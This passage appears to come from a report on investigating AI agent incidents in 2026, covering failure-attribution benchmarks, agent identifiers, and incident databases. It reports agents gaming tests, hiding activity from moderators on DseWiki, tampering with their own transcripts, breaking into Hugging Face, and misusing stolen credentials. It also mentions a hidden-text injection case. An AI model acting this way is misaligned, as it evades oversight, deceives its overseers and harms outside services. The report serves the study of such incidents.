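| Guo and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 811 runs of that system with an inserted error | 84.0% | 80.9% |
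| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs with an inserted error (89 for naming the agent) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The improvement in naming the step comes partly from greater precision. Deng and colleagues also tested the simplest approach from 2025, in which a model reads the whole log and answers at once. With the same underlying model as their best result, this approach named the exact step in only 17.9% of the 184 runs, but it came within one step in 46.7%, compared with 57.1% for their own method. Their method's lead is therefore about 35 points on exact steps, but about 10 when answers within one step count. An engineer who has to read the surrounding steps anyway would notice less difference than the exact-step figures suggest.

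The high scores on Who&When Pro need more caution because natural failures seem to be much harder to diagnose than the ones it contains. It has 12,326 labelled failures, each made by replaying a run and inserting one error, so the location of the error is certain. On runs of the same hand-built system, Magentic-One, Guo and colleagues named the right step for 80.9% of the inserted errors but only 31.0% of the natural ones. Length may explain part of the gap, since some of the natural runs had well over 100 steps. But accuracy on inserted errors was still 56.1% in runs where the agents took more than seven steps.

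Inserted errors can also leave traces that reveal their location without any diagnosis. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 Who&When Pro runs of an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning was enough to find it. A simple word-based classifier that processed each step separately found all 311 errors, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%.

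Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. The methods of Deng and Guo do not train on the labels, so they are less likely to depend on this shortcut, and Guo and colleagues also removed data fields that revealed inserted steps. On another benchmark, a word-based classifier scored 65.7% on inserted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but 20.0% on natural errors, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. A company choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore test it on its own real failures.

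Programs identify the kind of fault more accurately than its location in some tests, and less accurately in others. On Who&When Pro, the method of Deng and colleagues named the exact step in 80.3% of runs at best, but the kind of fault in only 41.0%. By contrast, in 1,354 runs with a known inserted fault, the system in *VERSE* (2026) named the kind correctly 62.0% of the time on its first try, but the exact step only 36.9% of the time. When the fault was a deleted edit, which leaves no step of its own to point to, the system named the exact step in 4.4% of cases but came within one step in 87.8%. Even a mistaken step that is present may look ordinary. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's internal representations of the decisive step differed little from those of the steps around it.

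The benchmark also assumes that an agent is to blame. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises engineers to rule out a faulty test or a broken environment first, because the fault sometimes lies outside the agent. It suggests storing a program's proposed diagnosis separately from the one a person signs, and warns that combining several automated readers does not by itself make them reliable. That fits the earlier finding that nine models amounted to about two independent votes. In Ines's case, a program might correctly name the step at which the agent sent the passport, but investigators would still need the application maker's records to explain why the filter let the hidden text through.

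### Agent identifiers

The investigator must first know whose logs to ask for. Ines remembers using the travel agency's agent, but her email provider may see only a message from her account. Railway was in a similar position with PocketOS because the token identified a customer's account, not the agent using it. An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions so that others can learn which system acted and for whom.

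Chan and colleagues describe how an identifier for an AI system could work. It would refer to an instance, roughly one session with one user, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently. It would contain a unique code, with one part for the system and one for the instance, along with further information or links to it. They suggest linking to the system card, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created the instance or that it created. The identifier could also include the deployer's name and safety certificates. The user's identity might be included only in high-stakes settings, and perhaps be visible only to the authorities.

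The company running the agent would issue the identifier at the start of the session. When the agent used a tool, its request to the outside service would include the identifier, which the service would store with its own record. If the agent created sub-agents, each would receive its own identifier with a link to its parent. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that directs sub-agents, perhaps run by different companies, to make scam calls. The telephone company records each caller's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses too, but more slowly.

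In Ines's case, an identifier stored with the email would have connected the leak to one session with the travel agency's agent. But every system that passes the email along has to keep the identifier. If the software company's email tool dropped it, the provider would see an ordinary message. Chan and colleagues expect that when one company builds on another's system, the two will have to cooperate to get the identifier to the end user.

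A digital signature lets a website check that the named company issued the identifier, and an encrypted connection prevents anyone from altering it on the way. Another technique can tie the identifier to a particular message. Together, these methods can show that a message came from a particular session. They can't show whether the attached information is accurate, whether the issuing company is honest, or why the agent acted.

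Identifiers can fail in several ways:

- **Copying.** An attacker who attaches Ines's identifier to another agent could make her look guilty. Chan and colleagues say that investigators should not treat an identifier as the sole or conclusive evidence.
- **Removal.** A user can paste the contents of one session into a new one, which breaks the link between them. People who run their own agents may never attach an identifier at all.
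- **Lack of adoption.** A website has little reason to ask for identifiers that few agents carry. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a service used only by agents could insist on them, but that this is harder for services that also deal with traditional software, which has no such identifiers.

Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments with agent identifiers, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. A service could limit how many requests it accepts from agents without identifiers instead of blocking those agents.

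Published safety policies give only indirect evidence of adoption since then. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues reviewed 11 developers' policies and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered "downstream attribution". NVIDIA's policy describes watermarks, which mark a text or image as AI-generated but would not show Ines's email provider which session had sent the message. Microsoft's describes a service for monitoring customers' applications and agents. The review did not cover internal practices, so companies may do more than they publish. In October 2026, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* was still proposing how to define an agent's identity without a central authority to issue it.

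### The privacy objection

The log needed to explain Ines's leak contains her passport, her travel plans and perhaps other people's emails, so keeping it creates another copy that someone could steal. Identifiers also put privacy at risk. Chan and colleagues compare them to cookies, because websites that record the same identifier could follow a long-running agent and learn a lot about its user. Governments could also force companies to reveal who is behind an identifier.

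Removing names offers limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. They also say that monitoring should require users' informed consent or rigorous anonymization. Consent has limits too, because Ines can agree to the storage of her own messages but can't consent for the people who wrote to her.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs, while the developer or deployer keeps the full version for investigators who request it. This exposes less data, but outsiders must then rely on the investigators, who may lack the technical expertise to analyse an AI failure in depth.

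A company could also store complete logs only briefly unless someone reports a problem. This works for sudden failures such as the PocketOS deletion, which Crane noticed within minutes, but it works poorly for diffuse ones. A customer whom the invoicing assistant overcharges by €2 may notice only months later, if ever, when the log has already been deleted. The company could keep times, version numbers and a list of tool commands for longer, without the content of the messages. In Ines's case, that shorter record would still show on 12 April that the travel agency's agent had sent an email just after opening the guesthouse's page, but it would not contain the hidden text.

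## How were the agent incidents of 2026 traced, and what stayed unknown?

In August 2026, a small group of researchers traced thousands of posts on a German wiki to OpenAI's agents without seeing any of the company's logs. The agents carried no identifiers that anyone could check, so the researchers relied on the names the agents had made up for themselves, the network addresses they posted from, and visits to the site from OpenAI's network.

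A month earlier, another group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI discovered its role within days of the news and later let outside investigators read more than a thousand of the agents' logs. The investigators could reconstruct much of the attack, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

### The posts on DseWiki

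DseWiki is a publicly editable site for German-speaking programmers. In the spring of 2026, agents turned it into a message board. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking up facts on the web, and they left one another answers and links. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) that the agents also shared ways to cheat and to hide what they were doing.

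Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives most of these dates:

- **11 May:** Agents make test edits on the practice page of another wiki.
- **24 May:** They begin posting on DseWiki.
- **2 June:** A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam.
- **16 June:** Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **19 June:** The agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and make backup copies with names that begin with ZZZ.
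- **21 June:** Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appear on the site.
- **22 June:** The posting stops, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July about a different topic.
- **Late August:** The researchers find the posts.
- **4 September:** They publish their report, and OpenAI confirms the episode the next day.

The harm was small. The agents overran a community's website, leaving its moderator to clean up, and tried to tamper with the site. One security researcher called this a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

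Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the report, found DseWiki without a tip. After the Hugging Face attack, they wondered whether other agents had left traces on the open internet, and asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to. Its suggestions included old wikis, and the researchers used a script to check each kind of site. The moderator had deleted pages from the wiki, but the researchers could rebuild them from its edit history.

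About 17,000 of the roughly 18,000 agent posts counted were on DseWiki. The rest were on other sites, including PublicTestWiki and the humour site Uncyclopedia.

### How strong was each clue?

About half of the users on DseWiki had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The names alone are weak evidence of one, because anyone can choose any username, and someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would have reason to choose names like these. A language model can also be wrong about which company made it.

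Network addresses are harder to fake, because a website sends its reply to the address that made the request. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out computers. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other organisations, so the figure is only weak evidence that OpenAI was involved. It is better evidence that one operator was behind the edits. The agents used more than 3,700 names, and if those names had belonged to unconnected people, they would not nearly all have edited an obscure wiki from the same company's data centres.

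The visits from San Francisco came from OpenAI's network, and the visitors browsed as a person would. Few people had any reason to look at DseWiki, and no news story had mentioned it yet. The visits show only that somebody at OpenAI was interested in the posts, and a hoax might have drawn the same interest. The timing makes the evidence much stronger, because the posting stopped a day after the first visit, as it would if the visitors could switch the agents off. This could have been a coincidence, since the agents' tasks may have ended after their busiest week. The burst in July also shows that nobody had stopped the activity for good.

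The agents' behaviour gave the researchers another clue. The agents worked faster than people can and concentrated on the kind of technical question that AI companies use to train and test models. This suggests that the agents came from an AI developer, but not which one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

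The clues are much stronger together because it is hard to find another explanation that fits them all. A hoaxer could have invented the names and rented computers from Azure, but would also have had to attract OpenAI's staff to the site and then stop at the right moment. Another AI company's agents might have posted from Azure, but that would not explain the visits by OpenAI's staff. The case against OpenAI was therefore strong before the company commented, although only OpenAI could settle it.

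### Why the public learned in September

The report appeared 103 days after the first post on DseWiki. The moderator had noticed the posts on the tenth day but treated them as spam. Many of the names on the wiki pointed to OpenAI, but a volunteer clearing spam could easily have taken them for a joke.

OpenAI explained the delay by saying that it had historically regarded misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, "largely as a research question" and had reported it in research publications. It considered the wiki posts another example of behaviour it had already described in its safety notes for GPT-5.6 and its research on internal coding agents. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack through its security process because the attack had breached the security of both companies. It added that the industry had no standard for reporting misalignment that appears during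 training, testing or use.

This explains why OpenAI did not publish a security notice, but not when it learned of the posts. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company's statement left this out. Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had known for weeks and kept the matter quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The visits from OpenAI's network began almost eleven weeks before the report. The employees who looked at the wiki in June may not have told senior staff, or senior staff may have known long before the attack.

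Four people also said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into similar activity more widely, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

Nobody has explained how so many agents settled on the same obscure site. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about the wiki in training, so each new agent started with that information. If he is right, deleting the pages would not have removed the cause. Outsiders can't test his idea without access to the model.

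On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started many agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system must break into software through a particular flaw. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. On 11 July, they got into Hugging Face's servers.

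Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Accounts differ by a day on when OpenAI discovered the truth. Willison gives 19 July, while SiliconANGLE relays the company's statement that it went public the day after the discovery, which would make it 20 July. OpenAI made the public announcement on Tuesday 21 July, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). That was ten days after the agents got into the servers and five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

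OpenAI could identify the agents because it held their transcripts, which are logs of everything each agent wrote and did. When it later gathered transcripts for outside investigators, it searched them for signs of the attack, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses and internal systems. Anyone with the transcripts could run such a search in moments, but they would first have to suspect the agents. OpenAI had some reason to suspect them. Several of its researchers told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and visitors from OpenAI's network had looked at DseWiki 17 days before the ExploitGym agents set up their message board.

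### What METR's investigators could see

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

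OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents had hidden their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last of these.

METR worked with two main sets of data:

- **The message board.** A copy of the main board contained about 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Many entries were fragments of a single file.
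- **The transcripts.** OpenAI provided about 1,300, including the agents' reasoning traces. Almost all came from 7 July or later.

The investigators began with only about 285 transcripts. They reported the gap, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set. With the extra data, they corrected some early mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a project stage, but learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

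They also tested how complete the larger set was by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing. A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure, but a large undisclosed group of agents on that board is unlikely.

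About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, because the flaw that the agent must use does not allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks soon worked out how to produce the right answers without breaking in. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the answers they already had would have been accepted.

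It is much harder to say which agent caused the attack. One agent found valid Hugging Face credentials on the internet and, a day later, found a weakness in the company's systems. Another reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and yet another was the first to run its own code on the servers. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in.

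One agent had organised much of the earlier work on cheating. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. The attack might have happened without it, since other coordinators were more prominent by then. A program that must name one responsible agent and one decisive step, as in the Who&When benchmark, would have no good answer here. OpenAI can act on the causes common to all the agents, including impossible tasks and a shared system through which they could communicate.

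### What the investigation could not settle

The transcripts were open to tampering. Because the agents thought a scorer would read them, at least 20% showed a clear interest in altering them. Some succeeded on a small scale. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command ran instead. METR found this kind of substitution in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and every case it found was an obvious test.

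The investigators saw no sign of more ambitious forgery, but acknowledged that a successful forgery might leave no trace. Agents could also have altered the message board, because they had gained administrator access to the system that held it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. Investigators of such agents therefore need at least one log that the agents cannot reach.

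Nobody could have read all the evidence in the time available. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, a person reading at an ordinary pace would need about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent failed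 to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

METR found no case in which an analysis agent had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The message counts and the broad sequence of events are less vulnerable to undetected lying than the descriptions of what the agents intended, which depend more on how the analysis agents chose and summarized excerpts.

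The investigators also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out the most direct test of the seventh question, how much the impossible tasks contributed. That test would be to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated. METR had to infer the answer from what the agents wrote and did.

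Several important matters were outside the agreed scope:

- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it;
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern;
- whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else;
- the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

OpenAI addressed some of these in its own technical report, where it said that agents also used other organisations' exposed credentials in the attack. METR had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims. METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

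Critics objected to the terms of the review. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

METR's report partly supports Krueger's point. Its investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. However, METR stood by its conclusions and said it had noted in the report anything important that OpenAI removed.

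Wildeford's comparison is less fair when applied to the evidence from the week of the attack, since most of it survived and reached the investigators. The investigation was limited more seriously by its scope. The report describes in detail what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but not whether OpenAI could have prevented it, because nobody from outside was allowed to investigate that question.

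### Agents that nobody has claimed

After the DseWiki report, volunteers searched other websites for agent activity. By 10 September, members of a group called Swarmchasers said they had traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could read what the agents had written, but for most of the new sites they could not tell who had run the agents.

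Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes several of the finds. Agents made almost 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had collected other people's API keys from the open web and used them to query a public database of American crime statistics. The agents had requested a single campus news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, so some of these queries, including one person's key, were visible on the university's public page of visitor statistics.

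Researchers linked these finds to the agents behind the DseWiki posts, but the evidence is weaker. On a site with only five posts, their all coming from the same cloud service is little evidence of a link, and no visits from a developer's network help identify the owner. Anyone could also have imitated the style of the posts after 4 September, so edits with earlier dates, such as those on the chemistry wiki between May and July, are more convincing.

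Larger organisations can do better because they keep their own records and have staff to examine them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published an investigation on 5 October. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation attributed to OpenAI's agents both a series of unauthorised edits and failed attempts to use a note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites. Some of the edits seemed intended to misuse a citation tool in the same way. The foundation was less certain about other agents that had used the note-taking tool to keep notes on their tasks, and called them "likely operated by OpenAI". It said only that the agents may have contributed to disruptions of its sites earlier in the year.

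### The cases compared

| Case | When the agents acted | Who noticed first | What identified the source | When the public learned the source | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 24 May to 2 July | The moderator, on 2 June, as spam | Names, addresses and visits from OpenAI's network, then OpenAI's confirmation | 4 September | When OpenAI learned of it; how the agents chose the site |
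| Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI's own investigation | 21 July | How training produced the behaviour; whether the same board served other attacks |
| Wikimedia | Earlier in 2026 | Not reported | The foundation's investigation | 5 October | Whether the agents disrupted its sites |
| Smaller sites | May to July on the chemistry wiki | Volunteers, in September | Similar posts and tasks, where anything did | Most have no confirmed source | Who ran the agents |

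The public learned the source of the Hugging Face break-in ten days after it happened, but learned the source of the DseWiki posts more than three months after the first one appeared. The wiki posts were on a public website the whole time, so the amount of evidence does not explain the difference. Hugging Face had a security team, and its announcement prompted OpenAI to make contact. The moderator of DseWiki took the posts for spam and deleted them.

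Some errors are even harder for the people affected to notice. In another case, an internal review at Anthropic found that its AI had filed 20 visa applications on a live government website. An official who receives a properly completed form has little reason to ask whether a person sent it, so such applications may be queued with the rest unless the developer checks its own agents' work.

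## What do public incident databases record, and how much do they miss?

Most research on AI incidents starts from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. All three can include an event only after someone has made it public, so none of them could have linked the posts on DseWiki to OpenAI's agents before 4 September 2026.

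### How an event gets in

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database, such as a news article or a court filing. An editor adds it to the existing record of the event or, if there is none, creates a new numbered record. A later lawsuit or official investigation goes into the record of the event that led to it. The editor also writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, because the database archives allegations without determining whether they are true.

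Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date a record by the day of the event, or by the first known harm if the harm continued over time. If neither date is known, editors use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report, and the date of the article only as a last resort. Editors normally leave out errors that stay inside a test. They also leave out ordinary outages, even when thousands of users complain.

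The OECD monitor does most of this work automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that involve AI and handles them in four steps:

1. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
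2. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label becomes the label for the event.
3. A language model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country, using three of the articles.
4. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether to merge the new event with any of them.

The monitor adds articles to an entry for four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably end up in a separate entry. It also warns that it does not independently verify the information.

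The AIAAIC Repository accepts submissions from the public. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that it contains more than 2,000 incidents. The AI Incident Database had reached record number 1618 by the end of July 2026, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December.

### Why the counts differ

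The AI Incident Database had 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute. The same report gives the OECD monitor's average as 326 incidents a month over six months, with a peak of 435 in January 2026. That average is almost eleven times the database's 2025 average of about 30 a month.

The monitor records more incidents than the AI Incident Database, even though its monthly figures leave out hazards and the database accepts near misses. The gap must come mostly from how the two collect incidents. The monitor searches the news in many languages every day, while a few editors at the AI Incident Database read and check each submission. The monitor also creates duplicates.

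The OECD monitor's total of 19,565 is harder to interpret because it includes hazards, and the language models apply that label very loosely. In early December, the monitor listed nine entries under 2 December 2026. Six were hazards, and five of those were about somebody giving a warning. In one, Elon Musk said that AI could lead to human extinction. In another, the Greek prime minister warned students about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), though a talk to students hardly fits the OECD's definition of a hazard.

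Even counts from the same database can differ. The security news site Cybernews found 346 cases for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, while Stanford HAI found 362, as TechRound reported. The counts differ most likely because editors keep adding events from past years. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton lists 148 records that the database added between May and July 2026. Of the first 100, 32 have dates in 2025 and eight have earlier dates, including a wrongful arrest in June 2021. The total for 2025 has therefore probably passed 362. This delay makes the most recent year look too low compared with earlier ones, so the published figures may understate the growth in recorded incidents from 2024 to 2025.

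The three collections overlap, so adding their counts would not give a better total. The PocketOS deletion, for example, is in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from all three to study how organisations respond to incidents, but those entries may cover fewer separate events.

### Which schemes record causes?

Researchers sort the records with several classification schemes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, designed one for harms. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covers a system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that made it fail. Researchers at MIT produced separate schemes for causes and areas of risk. The right-hand column of this table shows how each would probably apply to the PocketOS deletion.

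| Scheme | What it records | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Framework | Kind of harm, whether it is tangible, and whether it has happened yet | Tangible harm that happened: lost data and bookings |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | Purpose, technology and technical cause, each marked "known" or "potential" | Writing code; a language model; a "potential" cause |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment | AI system; unintentional; after deployment |
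| MIT domain taxonomy | One of seven areas of risk, divided into 24 smaller ones | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

Of the four schemes, only GMF records a technical cause. The MIT causal taxonomy records who or what acted, whether it was on purpose, and when, which is much less than an engineer would want to know. In another incident in the database, a Google coding agent reportedly deleted a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's cache. That incident would probably get the same three causal labels as PocketOS, even though only PocketOS involved a token with excessive permissions. None of the four schemes has an obvious place to record such a token.

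The AI Incident Database deliberately hosts several classification schemes, since reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to every record. One reason is the labour involved. For the CSET scheme, two people classify each incident independently and others review their work, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*.

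Popchanovska and colleagues propose another scheme, which classifies how people responded to an incident. They started from an MIT list of ways to reduce risk and added missing types of response, such as lawsuits, restrictions, financial measures and denial. At least one of the added types appeared in 77% to 81% of the entries they classified, depending on the collection. The labels are based on press reports, so a promise to fix a fault counts as a response even if nobody keeps it.

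### Can language models classify incidents?

MIT's AI Incident Tracker saves labour by using language models to classify the records in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of how well this works. Two reviewers with experience in AI research classified ten incidents separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The researchers compared eight language models' labels with these.

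For ratings on a scale, such as the severity of harm, they used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is how often one rater chose level i and the other chose level j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often chance would produce that pair. The weight wᵢⱼ is proportional to (i − j)², so a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

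Agreement between the two reviewers was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU AI Act. Four of the eight models scored below zero for agreement with the final labels on risk level. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' mistakes and suggest clearer instructions. With those instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five sets of labels in the test.

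This evidence is encouraging but weak. With only ten incidents, a single changed label can move a model's score by ten percentage points. The researchers also tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them. MIT plans a larger study that includes incidents set aside for checking.

The comparison also favours the models. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each reviewer independently chooses the right one 80% of the time. The reviewers will agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If their discussion always produces the right final label, a model that is right 70% of the time will agree with the final labels more often than the reviewers agreed with each other, even though it is less accurate than either of them.

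The tracker's broadest results are probably more reliable than its finer distinctions. MIT reports that about half of the incidents were intentional and only 2% happened before deployment. The Hugging Face attack would probably belong in that 2%, because it began in a test. Outsiders rarely learn of failures inside a company's tests, so the 2% may reflect what becomes public more than when failures occur.

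### Three entries for one event

AI agents began posting on DseWiki in May 2026. The OECD monitor has at least three entries on the affair, and none gives the correct year. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* puts its start in May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki and Attack* gives no year and combines the affair with the attack on Hugging Face.

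The wrong years probably come from the language model that writes the summaries. News articles often leave out the current year, and the headline of Seetharaman and Satter's report dated the episode to "this spring". A model turning such a phrase into a date may guess a year from its training data.

The duplicates probably come from the four-day limit. OpenAI announced its disclosure scheme 12 days after the researchers' report, so articles about the scheme would have appeared too late to be added to an entry from the first week. The system should still have detected that the summaries were similar, but different years and an added second attack may have made them look like different events.

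The third entry also lists the agents' disruption of "critical online infrastructure" as grounds for its label, but DseWiki was a hobby site that hardly anyone had been editing. Anyone using the monitor's explanations to count attacks on critical infrastructure would have to find and remove this case by hand.

The effect on a trend depends on whether the error rate changes. If every event had two entries every year, the totals would be twice as high but the growth rate would be correct. Suppose instead that 2024 and 2026 each have 100 real events, but longer news coverage raises the average number of entries per event from 1.1 to 1.5. Suppose also that a tenth of the 2026 entries are misdated to 2024.

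| | 2024 | 2026 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Entries with duplicates | 110 | 150 | 36% |
| Entries with duplicates and wrong years | 125 | 135 | 8% |

In this example, the final growth rate is close to the true one only because the second error cancels most of the first. An analyst who corrected the dates but not the duplicates would get a less accurate rate.

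Wrong dates matter even more for new kinds of failure, because there are few cases. A researcher trying to date the first time a large group of agents took over a public website could find the second DseWiki entry and place the event three years too early.

The monitor also dates each entry in its main list, but the date can be that of the news coverage rather than the event. It listed Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books under 2 December 2026, although the company had agreed to it in 2025.

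### What the press favours

Cybernews counted 346 cases for 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes. Of the 132 fraud cases, 107 used deepfakes. Only 37 cases involved violent or unsafe content, such as chatbots giving dangerous advice.

The invoicing assistant's €2 overcharges don't make a good news story, but deepfake scams do. A woman in Florida lost $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice, and a British widow lost £500,000 to someone who used AI to impersonate the actor Jason Momoa.

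The 148 records from May to July 2026 show the same imbalance. Atherton puts 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence, but only five under economic harms, employment, pricing and profiling, where many diffuse failures would belong. Those five include alleged coordination of petrol prices and hidden scoring of job applicants.

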